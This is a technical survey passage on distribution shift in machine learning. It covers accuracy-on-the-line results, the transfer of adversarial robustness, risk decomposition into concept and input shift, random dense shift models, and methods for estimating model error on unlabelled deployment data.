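If real shifts were aimed at single predictors, two predictors with equal training accuracy could score very differently after the shift, and the targeted one would do worst. Random dense shift should affect similar predictors by similar amounts, because it has no target. If shift is low-rank, the mean representations of environments should differ along a few directions, and a new environment should differ along the same ones. The low-rank model doesn't predict how predictors will rank after the shift, because that depends on how much each relies on the shift subspace.

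### Accuracy before and after natural shifts

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran a decade's worth of published classifiers on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

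$$1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%.$$

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Both slopes are above 1, so better models lost less accuracy. This is evidence against researchers having tuned their models to the old test images. If they had, the later models should have lost more, because they had the most opportunity for such tuning. The new images were apparently a little harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

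Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. For each of four natural shifts, they fitted a line to the 78 models with no special robustness training. The squared correlation was 1.00 for the new ImageNet test set, 0.95 for ObjectNet (photographs of objects in varied scenes), and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

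In the largest of these studies, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models. They plotted $\Phi^{-1}$ of each accuracy instead of the accuracy itself, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the lines straighter. The table gives some of their results.

| Training data | Data after the shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images from the same source | 1,060 | 0.997 |
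| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New images from the same source | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

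On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression lay on the same line as deep networks. Changing the size of a model, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it. Some methods for estimating error without labels rely on this regularity.

The classical bounds don't explain why the second accuracy was predictable even though it was much lower than the first. They limit the gap between the two accuracies using a distance between the distributions, so they can predict the second accuracy precisely only when it nearly equals the first.

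### What a line says about the shift

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the $d$ features are normal with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length 1 is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$ before the shift. Putting the new mean and variance into the same formula gives

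$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is a line that all classifiers share. The second term differs between classifiers, but it nearly vanishes when $d$ is large, because a random direction in $d$ dimensions has an inner product of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with any fixed $\theta$.

In a simulation, Miller and colleagues used $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $d=100{,}000$. If $\sigma=1$, every classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, to within a few hundredths of a point. Now suppose an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses $\Delta$. Two classifiers both have 95% accuracy, but 64% of the squared length of each weight vector lies along a useless direction that the other ignores. If the adversary points $\Delta$ against the first classifier's useless direction, that classifier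 falls to 77% while the other stays at 87.5%. Since they had the same accuracy before the shift, they can't both be on the line afterwards.

ImageNet-A, one of the datasets in the study by Taori and colleagues, contains only images that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on it. Among better models, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy therefore bends sharply at the ResNet-50, which did not happen with any of the four natural shifts above. Taori and colleagues describe a similar case in language, a test of common sense called Swag, whose developers filtered its questions against existing models. The best of those models scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

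The lines are good evidence that these natural shifts were not aimed at individual models. They don't rule out a shift that exploits a weakness all the models share, because that would lower all their accuracies together. They also don't show that the shifts had low rank. In the theory above, the shift has rank one because the mean for each label moves by a single vector. That shift produces a line, but other rank-one shifts produce the opposite pattern.

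For example, suppose one feature has mean $y$ at every hospital, and an environmental feature has mean $2y$ at the training hospital, $1.5y$ at hospital A and $-y$ at hospital B. Both features have variance 1. Four classifiers add the two features, each with a different weight on the environmental one.

| Weight on the environmental feature | Training hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
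| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 96.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 32.7% |

Both shifts move the data along the same single direction. The classifiers that did better in training still do better at hospital A, but their order is reversed at hospital B. A benchmark made of hospitals like A would show an upward trend and favor classifiers that rely on the feature that fails at B. An upward trend may therefore reflect which environments the benchmark's designers happened to collect.

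### Exceptions to the line

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports reversals like the one at hospital B in several datasets. In such cases, researchers who choose models by their accuracy before the shift will miss the ones that do best after it. Many researchers who study shift choose their models this way, so they can't detect these reversals.

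The exception closest to this report's hospital examples is Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in tissue images from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend between accuracy on the training hospitals and accuracy at a hospital left out of training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

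The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the tissue. A few physical causes like these could plausibly produce a low-rank shift. If the training data doesn't determine how much a network relies on stain colour, equally accurate networks would lose very different amounts of accuracy. Miller and colleagues also suspected that many images in the set are near-copies of one another. In a CIFAR-10 experiment that imitated this, having fewer distinct test images increased the spread much more than having fewer distinct training images. Some of the variation at the new hospital may therefore come from a test set that is effectively small.

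A dense change with no target can also break the linear trend. Adding independent noise of equal variance to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. The theory predicts this difference. Some directions vary very little in ordinary images, so a model can give them large weights without harming its training accuracy. Noise of equal strength in all directions then hurts that model more than others. Noise with the covariance of the images scales up the existing variation and lowers the accuracy of all linear models in the same way.

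Pretrained networks do not always follow the usual line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on it for new CIFAR-10 images and for satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife camera images. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning lost less accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images than the usual line predicts. Two CLIP models, also used without fine-tuning, were slightly above the line. In terms of the theory, the extra training data may contain information about $\Delta$, in which case $\theta$ is no longer independent of the shift.

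This matters for language models, which learn from enormous collections of text. Miller and colleagues mention linear trends on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and in concurrent work on language. But those results date from 2021 or earlier, when researchers usually trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another. For a language model in 2026, it is often unclear which test counts as "before the shift", because the training text may have included material from both sides of it. A line fitted to older models is therefore weak evidence of how a current one will behave on new kinds of text.

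### Does adversarial robustness carry over?

If the ball of small perturbations were a good model of natural shift, adversarially trained networks should do well on natural shifts. But a more accurate model usually does better after a shift anyway, so Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is the accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts from the model's original accuracy. With the line of Recht and colleagues, an ImageNet model with 80% original accuracy should get 68.6% on the new images. If it gets 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is how much the special training changes a model's accuracy after the shift.

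The testbed included 86 models with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or unusual data augmentation. On the new ImageNet test set, effective robustness had a correlation of $-0.05$ with robustness to norm-bounded attacks and 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. Resistance to attacks therefore did not predict effective robustness to this natural shift.

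Robustness carried over better to shifts that resemble small perturbations. One test scored models on the worst of about 20 neighbouring video frames, which look nearly the same to people. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But adversarial training also lowered their ordinary accuracy. Among ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged $-8.5$ points on the first dataset and $-0.7$ on the second, so the same architecture without adversarial training usually did better even on the worst frames.

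ImageNet-R, a collection of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, is a more favourable case. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on it. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this benefit, because the change from a photograph to a sculpture is larger than the tiny pixel changes it covers. The training may have made the network rely less on fine texture, but this can't be determined from accuracy alone.

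Training on much more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and its effect was small and inconsistent. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy loss on the new ImageNet images from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of $-0.23$ points.

These results are from 2020. Adversarially trained models have since become much more accurate on ordinary images, as the RobustBench figures showed, which should reduce the accuracy loss that made relative robustness negative. Higher ordinary accuracy doesn't by itself imply higher effective robustness, because the line already accounts for it. In the 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues described earlier, robust models agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another, which also gives little reason to expect that robustness to small perturbations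 extends far outside the ball.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

The image benchmarks so far mainly involve changes in the inputs, because a photograph of a dog shows a dog in any dataset. In tables of data about people, such as patient records, the same recorded inputs may go with different outcomes in different places. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that shift in such tables had received little research attention.

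Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a way to measure how much each kind of change contributes. Let $R_P(x)$ be the expected loss on inputs $x$ when the labels follow the training distribution, and $R_Q(x)$ the same when they follow the deployment distribution. One can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to

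$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large where both input densities $p$ and $q$ are large. The increase in risk is then a sum of three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\;&\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P(X)]\big)\\&+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)-R_P(X)]\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q(X)]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q(X)]\big).\end{aligned}$$

The middle term is the drop in performance due to concept shift. The first term is large if the inputs common to both places are harder than the typical training input, and the last is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

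The analyst has no direct samples from $S$ but can obtain them by reweighting the training and deployment data. This requires training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are of equal size and the classifier gives $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$ of coming from deployment, each training example gets weight $\pi(x)$ and each deployment example gets weight $1-\pi(x)$. Examples from each sample therefore count most when they look like examples from the other. The method needs labels from both training and deployment, though fewer from deployment than it would take to train a new model.

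*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* applies this to models that use American census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives each term's contribution in percentage points.

| Training data and deployment data | Harder shared inputs | Concept shift | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
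| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The model trained on data from West Virginia was right 70% of the time in that state and 61% in Maryland. Cai and colleagues had left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states, so they knew that most of the loss in accuracy should appear as concept shift. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. In the second case, new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the third, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise it from 69% to 80%.

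The split depends on the choice of $S$. Suppose 10% of patients are old at the training hospital and 50% are old at the new one. A model misclassifies 5% of young patients at both hospitals, but its error rate on old patients is 20% at the training hospital and 30% at the new one. Its overall error rises from 6.5% to 17.5%. Since old patients make up only 21% of the shared distribution $S$, the method attributes 2.1 of those 11 points to concept shift. But if the error rate on old patients had stayed at 20%, overall error at the new hospital would have been 5 points lower. A small concept-shift term therefore doesn't mean that changes in the labels are unimportant at the new hospital.

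The same method can diagnose a change in a learned representation $\phi(X)$ if $\phi(X) $ replaces $X$. On satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabelled deployment images to learn a representation that looks the same before and after the shift. Domain-adversarial training reduced the two input terms from 2.82 and 4.62 points to 0.25 and 1.49, but the concept-shift term rose from $-0.04$ to 5.29 points, so the total loss was nearly the same.

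Deleting a shift subspace carries a similar risk. Matching the representation's distribution across environments doesn't ensure that a given representation has the same label in each one. In this case, the ordinary representation had almost no concept shift, and trying to make it invariant added more.

### Concept shift in census tables

Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* reports results from WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong that uses this decomposition. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of the benchmark's 169 pairs of training and deployment data with a significant loss of performance. Accuracy before and after the shift was correlated only when changes in the inputs dominated, so the linear trends found on image data are a poor guide for these tables.

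The 80% figure describes pairs chosen because performance fell, so it doesn't show how common concept shift is among all shifts. The figure also depends on which columns the table has. For example, an income model trained in California did badly in Puerto Rico, where the main language is different. The concept shift was concentrated in occupations that require language skills, and adding language features to the Californian data improved predictions in Puerto Rico. The cause was simple, but it was not a movement along a few directions of the existing representation, and deleting directions could not have supplied the missing information.

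*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses WhyShift's software to separate input shift from concept shift when evaluating TabPFN v2, a pretrained model for tabular data.

Namkoong also describes an analysis of 10,000 models trained with DRO. The experiment varied the type of model, the distance that defines the shift set, the set's radius and the method for choosing settings. The type of model mattered most, and whether a model was tree-based made more difference than the choice of shift set. The effect of the shift set varied between prediction tasks, and DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state.

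In one test, researchers trained tree-based models to predict whether people with low incomes have public health insurance, using the worst-case distribution from DRO with a KL budget. The lowest accuracy across 50 deployment states improved, but overall accuracy across the states fell a lot. The worst-case distribution evidently helped with the worst state but didn't resemble the data from most other states.

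Restricting the adversary to selected columns sometimes worked better, but the results varied greatly with the choice of columns. For a shift from Nebraska to Louisiana, the relation between income and insurance changed most, which suggests letting the adversary vary that relation. This gives some support for restricting the directions of shift, but a designer needs data from Louisiana as well as Nebraska to identify the right directions this way.

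### Random dense shift

Adversarial and low-rank models both single out particular changes, whereas random dense shift assumes that no part of the distribution is special. Jeong and Rothenhäusler intend it for cases such as replication studies, where research teams follow the same protocol but differ in many small, unintended ways.

The $K$ training datasets are modeled as samples from randomly perturbed versions of the deployment distribution $P^0$.

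1. Write each data point as a function $h(U)$ of a number $U$ that is uniform between 0 and 1. This is possible for practically any kind of data.
2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $m$ bins of equal width.
3. For dataset $k$, draw a random positive weight $W^k_j$ for each bin $j$, independently across bins.
4. Multiply the probability of each bin by its weight, divide by the average weight so that the total is 1, and draw the dataset from the result.

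The weights of different datasets may be correlated. If two hospitals serve similar populations, for instance, their datasets may put extra weight on the same bins.

The main result is a central limit theorem, in which the number of bins plays the role usually played by the number of examples. Let $\phi_k$ be any function of a data point with finite variance and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}^k[\phi_k]$ its average in dataset $k$. When $m$ is large, but small compared with the number of examples in each dataset,

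$$\sqrt m\begin{pmatrix}\hat{\mathbb{E}}^1[\phi_1]-\mathbb{E}^0[\phi_1]\\ \vdots\\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}^K[\phi_K]-\mathbb{E}^0[\phi_K]\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;N\big(0,\;\Sigma^W\odot\mathrm{Var}_{P^0}(\phi)\big),\qquad \Sigma^W_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W^i,W^j)}{\mathbb{E}[W^i]\,\mathbb{E}[W^j]}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_{P^0}(\phi)$ is the covariance matrix of $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Each function's average moves by a normally distributed amount whose scale is proportional to the function's standard deviation. The same matrix $\Sigma^W$ describes how similar the datasets are for every function. More examples from the same hospital don't reduce these errors, because they don't increase $m$.

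For example, suppose the weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean, so $\Sigma^W_{11}=1$, and there are 400 bins. A classifier with 5% error has a 0-or-1 loss with standard deviation 0.218, so its error rate at a perturbed hospital typically differs from 5% by $0.218/\sqrt{400}$, or 1.1 percentage points. The chi-squared divergence between the two distributions is about 1, and an adversary limited to the same divergence could raise the error rate to 27%. The adversary's shift is the same size but changes the error rate about 20 times as much, because all of it goes toward giving more weight to the cases the classifier gets wrong.

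Small groups are less stable. For a group that makes up 4% of patients and also has a 5% error rate, the typical change is five times as large, about 5.5 points. The distribution of labels given inputs also changes, so the covariate-shift assumption fails even though the labels did not change systematically.

This model doesn't fully explain the image results. Under the model, a fixed predictor's error is as likely to fall as to rise, yet all 78 standard ImageNet models did worse on the new images. One unlucky draw could have affected all of them because their errors overlap, but the experiment by Recht and colleagues with easier images suggests that the new images were systematically harder.

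### Testing random dense shift

Jeong and Rothenhäusler first looked for this kind of shift in gene expression data (how active each gene is) from 450 donors and 44 tissues. They treated each tissue as an environment. For 1,000 random pairs of genes, they computed the average standardised product of the two expression levels in each tissue, then compared tissues.

For some pairs of tissues, the 1,000 points lay near a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.708 in one example, but for another pair $R^2$ was 0.017. By the theorem, if the functions are uncorrelated, each function's pair of changes in two tissues is like an independent draw from the same two-dimensional normal distribution, whose correlation comes from $\Sigma^W$. The points therefore lie near a line only when the tissues are similar.

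The shape of the distribution is more informative than these $R^2$ values, which are not a strict test of the model because it allows either result. Under random dense shift, the standardised changes should follow a normal curve, whereas a shift confined to a few genes would leave most pairs unchanged and move some a lot. With brain cortex as the deployment tissue, they did follow a normal curve. But these are averages over many genes in tissues that share donors, and shifts between hospitals may look different.

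The model can also be used to combine datasets. If dataset $k$ gets weight $\beta_k$, the expected excess risk at deployment is proportional to $\beta^\top\Sigma^W\beta$, so the best weights minimise it. One can estimate these weights without deployment labels by finding the weighted combination of training datasets whose input averages best match those at deployment. For brain cortex, the method gave a weight of 0.78 to the frontal cortex, 0.17 to the cerebellum, 0.05 to one type of fat tissue and almost none to another.

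The income test used census data from California and Puerto Rico to predict people's incomes in each of the other states. Jeong and Rothenhäusler started with Californian data and gradually added data from Puerto Rico. They compared equal weights for everyone, individual weights that correct for covariate shift, and one weight per source, which their own method chose by matching the frequencies of about 500 occupations.

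For Texas, adding a little Puerto Rican data reduced the error of all three methods. Adding more raised the error under equal weights and individual weights, but the error stayed low under the new method. For Washington, the added data raised the error of the first two methods from the start, while the new method gave Puerto Rico a weight close to zero. The other states resembled one of these two cases.

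Correlation between the perturbations could explain the difference between the two states. Suppose the perturbations of the two sources have variances 1 and 4. If they are independent, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, because the worse source still cancels some of the better one's error. If their covariance is 1, the best weight for the worse source is zero.

The test supports the weighting method more than the random dense shift model. The differences between Puerto Rico and California in language and economy are large and systematic, and any method that detected that Puerto Rico was unlike Washington would have avoided the problem. Individual weights failed at least partly because they assume covariate shift, which is doubtful because the data lack a language feature. Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect some shifts to combine dense and sparse changes and need a hybrid model, which they leave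 for future work.

### Checks before relying on a shift model

A practitioner with data from several hospitals can test the low-rank assumption directly. After scaling each feature to variance 1, they form the matrix of mean differences described earlier, this time subtracting the average of the hospital means from each hospital's mean. The matrix's singular values measure how far the hospitals spread along each independent direction. With six hospitals, at most five of these values are non-zero.

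Sampling error alone produces some spread. With 15 uncorrelated features and 1,000 patients per hospital, the largest singular value due to chance is about $(\sqrt5+\sqrt{15})/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.19$. With real data, shuffling the hospital labels among the patients and repeating the calculation gives the chance level. Values of 3.1, 1.4, 0.19, 0.14 and 0.1 would suggest a shift of rank two. Under random dense shift with 400 bins and independent weights, as in the example above, all five values would lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.4, with no sharp drop.

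A clear drop after two singular values doesn't prove that the hospitals differ in only two directions. The calculation uses only the means of recorded features, so it misses differences in covariance, in how labels depend on the features, and in anything nobody recorded, like language in the income data. The singular values also depend on how the features are scaled, and a direction with a small singular value can matter if the predictor gives it a large weight. Most importantly, six hospitals can't show in which directions a seventh will differ, so one should also leave out each of the six in turn and run the earlier test on its shift.

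One can check for random dense shift by plotting the standardised changes of many functions against a normal curve. A few extreme values suggest a sparse shift on top of the dense one. If the deployment data have no labels, the plot can include only functions of the inputs, so a change in the labels can go unnoticed.

When some deployment labels are available, the decomposition can show whether concept shift accounts for much of the loss. But the result is unreliable if a classifier can separate the two sets of inputs almost perfectly, because they then have hardly any inputs in common. The hospital classifier in the X-ray study was almost never wrong, so the method would have had very few shared inputs to compare there. It might still work with a small set of clinical measurements in place of the images.

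The earlier advice to compare several trained versions of a model on shifted data also applies here. If plotting their accuracies after the shift against those before it gives points close to a line, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because all the versions may share a weakness, or the new hospital may resemble hospital A in the earlier example.

The most direct check is to measure the model's error rate at a hospital whose data was not used in training. This captures the combined effect of every kind of shift at that hospital, but it is weak evidence about the error rate at the next one. Even after a fixed model has been tested at five new hospitals, there is a 1 in 6 chance that its error rate at a sixth will be higher than at all five, if all six are random draws from the same population. The measurement is valid only if the hospital's data does not influence any decision about the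 model. Someone who tries 50 methods on that data and keeps the best has used it for training, and needs another hospital to measure the error.

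## Estimating error on unlabelled deployment data

A hospital that has just installed a model can collect thousands of films within weeks, but radiologists need much longer to label them, so it would help to estimate the model's error rate from the unlabelled films. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, and some work well on standard benchmarks, but none can work for every kind of shift.

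In the scanner example, suppose that the average predicted severity at a new hospital is 2 units higher than before. If a new scanner caused the increase, the squared error has risen by 4, from 0.25 to 4.25. If the patients really are 2 units more ill, the error is still 0.25. The features have the same distribution in both cases, so any error estimate based on them, however many films are collected, is the same in both and must be off by at least 2 in one of them.

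*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even if we know the training distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs perfectly, we can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible distribution of labels given inputs. Assuming either covariate shift (with no inputs that were absent in training) or label shift is enough, but the two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

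For example, suppose half the training patients have pneumonia, and a certain shadow appears on 80% of their films and on 10% of the others. A classifier that looks only for the shadow has an error rate of 15%. At the new hospital, the shadow appears on 17% of films instead of 45%. Under label shift, 10% of patients there have pneumonia, and the error rate is $0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.1=11\%$. Under covariate shift, the classifier is still wrong on 11.1% of films with the shadow and 18.2% of films without it, so the error rate is 17%. The unlabelled films are consistent with both assumptions, so we can't tell from them whether the classifier has improved or got worse.

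### Importance weighting

Someone who accepts covariate shift can estimate the deployment risk by reweighting labelled held-out data from the training hospital:

$$\hat R_Q(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $w$ is the density ratio from earlier, and we need the unlabelled films only to estimate it. In both worlds above, the estimated error is 0.25, which is right if the patients are more ill but badly wrong if the scanner caused the shift.

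Even when covariate shift holds, uneven weights waste data, because a few patients end up determining most of the estimate. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}.$$

Suppose the features are normal and uncorrelated with variance 1, and the shift adds $\delta$ to their mean. The weights are then $w(x)=\exp(\delta\cdot x-\|\delta\|^2/2)$, and their mean square is $\exp(\|\delta\|^2)$, so

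$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,e^{-\|\delta\|^2}.$$

A shift of 0.2 in each of 100 features has squared length 4 and reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 patients to 183. The same shift in only two features has squared length 0.08 and leaves an effective sample size of about 9,200. For an error rate near 5%, the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points with 183 patients and 0.2 with 9,200.

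A low-rank shift therefore helps here only if it is also short. If a shift of length 2 were confined to two features, the effective sample size would still be 183. Low rank does make $w$ easier to estimate when the ratio depends on only a few known features, because one can ignore the rest.

The effective sample size calculated from observed weights can also be too optimistic. With a shift of length 4, a typical deployment patient is four standard deviations from the training mean in the direction of the shift. A sample of 10,000 training patients would on average contain only 0.3 who are at least that far out. The patients who should get the largest weights are probably missing, so the observed weights look more even than they should. (The same weights can be used to adjust prediction sets, with the same weakness.)

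### Three independent views

The method in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) assumes that the input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another given the label. It doesn't require covariate shift or any similarity between training and deployment.

A simple case shows why this helps. Three pneumonia detectors each look at different evidence. Detector $i$ has error rate $e_i$, the same for sick and healthy patients, and the detectors make their mistakes independently. Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a_{ij}$ satisfies

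$$2a_{ij}-1=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j).$$

Suppose that on unlabelled films detectors 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. Then

$$(1-2e_1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64,$$

and $e_1$ is 10%. The other error rates come out at 20% and 30%. With only two detectors there would be one equation for two unknowns.

The equation also has the solution $e_1=90\%$, in which all three detectors are wrong more often than right. Unlabelled data cannot rule this out, because swapping the names of the two labels does not change how often the detectors agree. Steinhardt and Liang therefore estimate the lowest risk over all ways of naming the labels, which is the true risk if the model is at least roughly aligned with the correct names.

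Their full method handles several labels and smooth losses, as long as the loss is a sum of one term per view plus a term that doesn't involve the label:

1. On unlabelled deployment data, compute the average of each view's vector of scores, and the averages of products of two and three such vectors.
2. Use tensor decomposition, a three-way relative of matrix factorisation, to find the label frequencies and the average scores for each label that would produce these averages.
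3. Match the recovered labels to the real names in the way that gives the lowest risk.
4. Compute the risk from the recovered quantities.

In practice, the number of examples this requires grows roughly as the cube of the number of labels. It does not grow with the dimension of the input, but it is larger when one label is very rare or when two labels produce similar scores.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits built to satisfy the assumption. Each image interleaved the pixels of three different pictures of the same digit. They trained a model on 10,000 normal images and dimmed the test images, more strongly towards the edges. Using 10,000 unlabelled test images, the method estimated the risk accurately across the range of distortions.

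Real films are unlikely to satisfy the assumption exactly. If one of the new hospital's two scanners blurs the whole film, all three views get worse on the same patients. The detectors then make mistakes together, which raises their agreement and makes the estimate too optimistic. In the extreme case, three detectors that always make the same mistakes agree on every film and appear perfect. Steinhardt and Liang allow the views to depend on a hidden variable more detailed than the label, such as the way a 4 is written, but the views must still be independent given that variable. They leave open how much dependence the method can tolerate.

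### Confidence thresholds

Classifiers usually report a probability for each label, so the simplest estimate of accuracy is the average probability of the predicted label, called the average confidence. A network whose probabilities are right on average in training is often overconfident after a shift, so this estimate is often too high.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to rank examples. They choose a threshold on labelled held-out data so that the share of examples with confidence below it equals the error rate. The estimated deployment error is the share of deployment examples below the same threshold. If a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 held-out films, the threshold goes just above the 50 least confident predictions. If 120 of 1,000 films from the new hospital fall below it, the estimated error is 12%.

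The 50 films below the threshold may not be the same 50 that the network got wrong. ATC's error estimate is still correct if there are as many correct predictions below the threshold as wrong ones above it. The threshold is chosen to make this true on the held-out data, and ATC assumes that it stays true at deployment. If the network makes more confident mistakes at the new hospital, the estimate will be too low, unless the number of unsure but correct predictions rises by as much.

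The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each estimate was from the true accuracy. All the methods used probabilities recalibrated on held-out training data. "Reweighting" is importance weighting based only on the network's confidence, and "two networks" estimates the error rate as the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree.

| Shift | Average confidence | Reweighting | Two networks | ATC |
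|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.89 | 5.74 | 4.77 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.02 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 12.84 | 4.31 | 5.74 | 2.72 |
| Living-17, same subtypes as in training | 10.46 | 11.05 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.11 | 26.96 | 23.53 | 11.39 |

Living-17 groups ImageNet classes into broader ones, so a test image can belong to a familiar class but an unfamiliar subtype. ATC is still the best method there, but its estimates are off by 11 points on average, which is too much for most deployment decisions. On a similar dataset, Nonliving-26, new subtypes raised its average estimation error to 18 points.

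Garg and colleagues also analyse a toy problem with one reliable feature and one that is spuriously correlated with the label. If only the strength of the spurious correlation changes, ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy as the amount of data grows, but if the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Agreement between networks

On several of the image benchmarks described earlier, many models' accuracies before and after a shift lie near a line. When this happens, we can use the line to predict a new model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before, but fitting the line requires deployment labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that agreement between networks, meaning how often they make the same prediction, often follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so we can use it to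 estimate the line from unlabelled deployment data.

Their simpler algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a collection of trained networks. For every pair, compute how often the two agree on held-out training data and how often they agree on deployment data.
2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to all these rates and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
3. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to each network's held-out accuracy, put it through the same line, and convert the result back to an accuracy.

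On one set of new CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line had slope 0.857 and intercept $-0.205$. For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, this predicts 88.6% on the new images. The true accuracy line, with slope 0.842 and intercept $-0.216$, gives 87.9%.

The other version, ALine-D, also uses how much each particular network agrees with the rest. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, then for every pair of networks $h$ and $h'$

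$$\frac{z_Q(h)+z_Q(h')}{2}=z_Q(h,h')+a\left(\frac{z_P(h)+z_P(h')}{2}-z_P(h,h')\right),$$

where $z(h)$ is $\Phi^{-1}$ of a network's accuracy and $z(h,h')$ is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the pair's agreement. Only the two accuracies on the left are unknown. Three networks give three equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies, and with more networks one finds the best fit.

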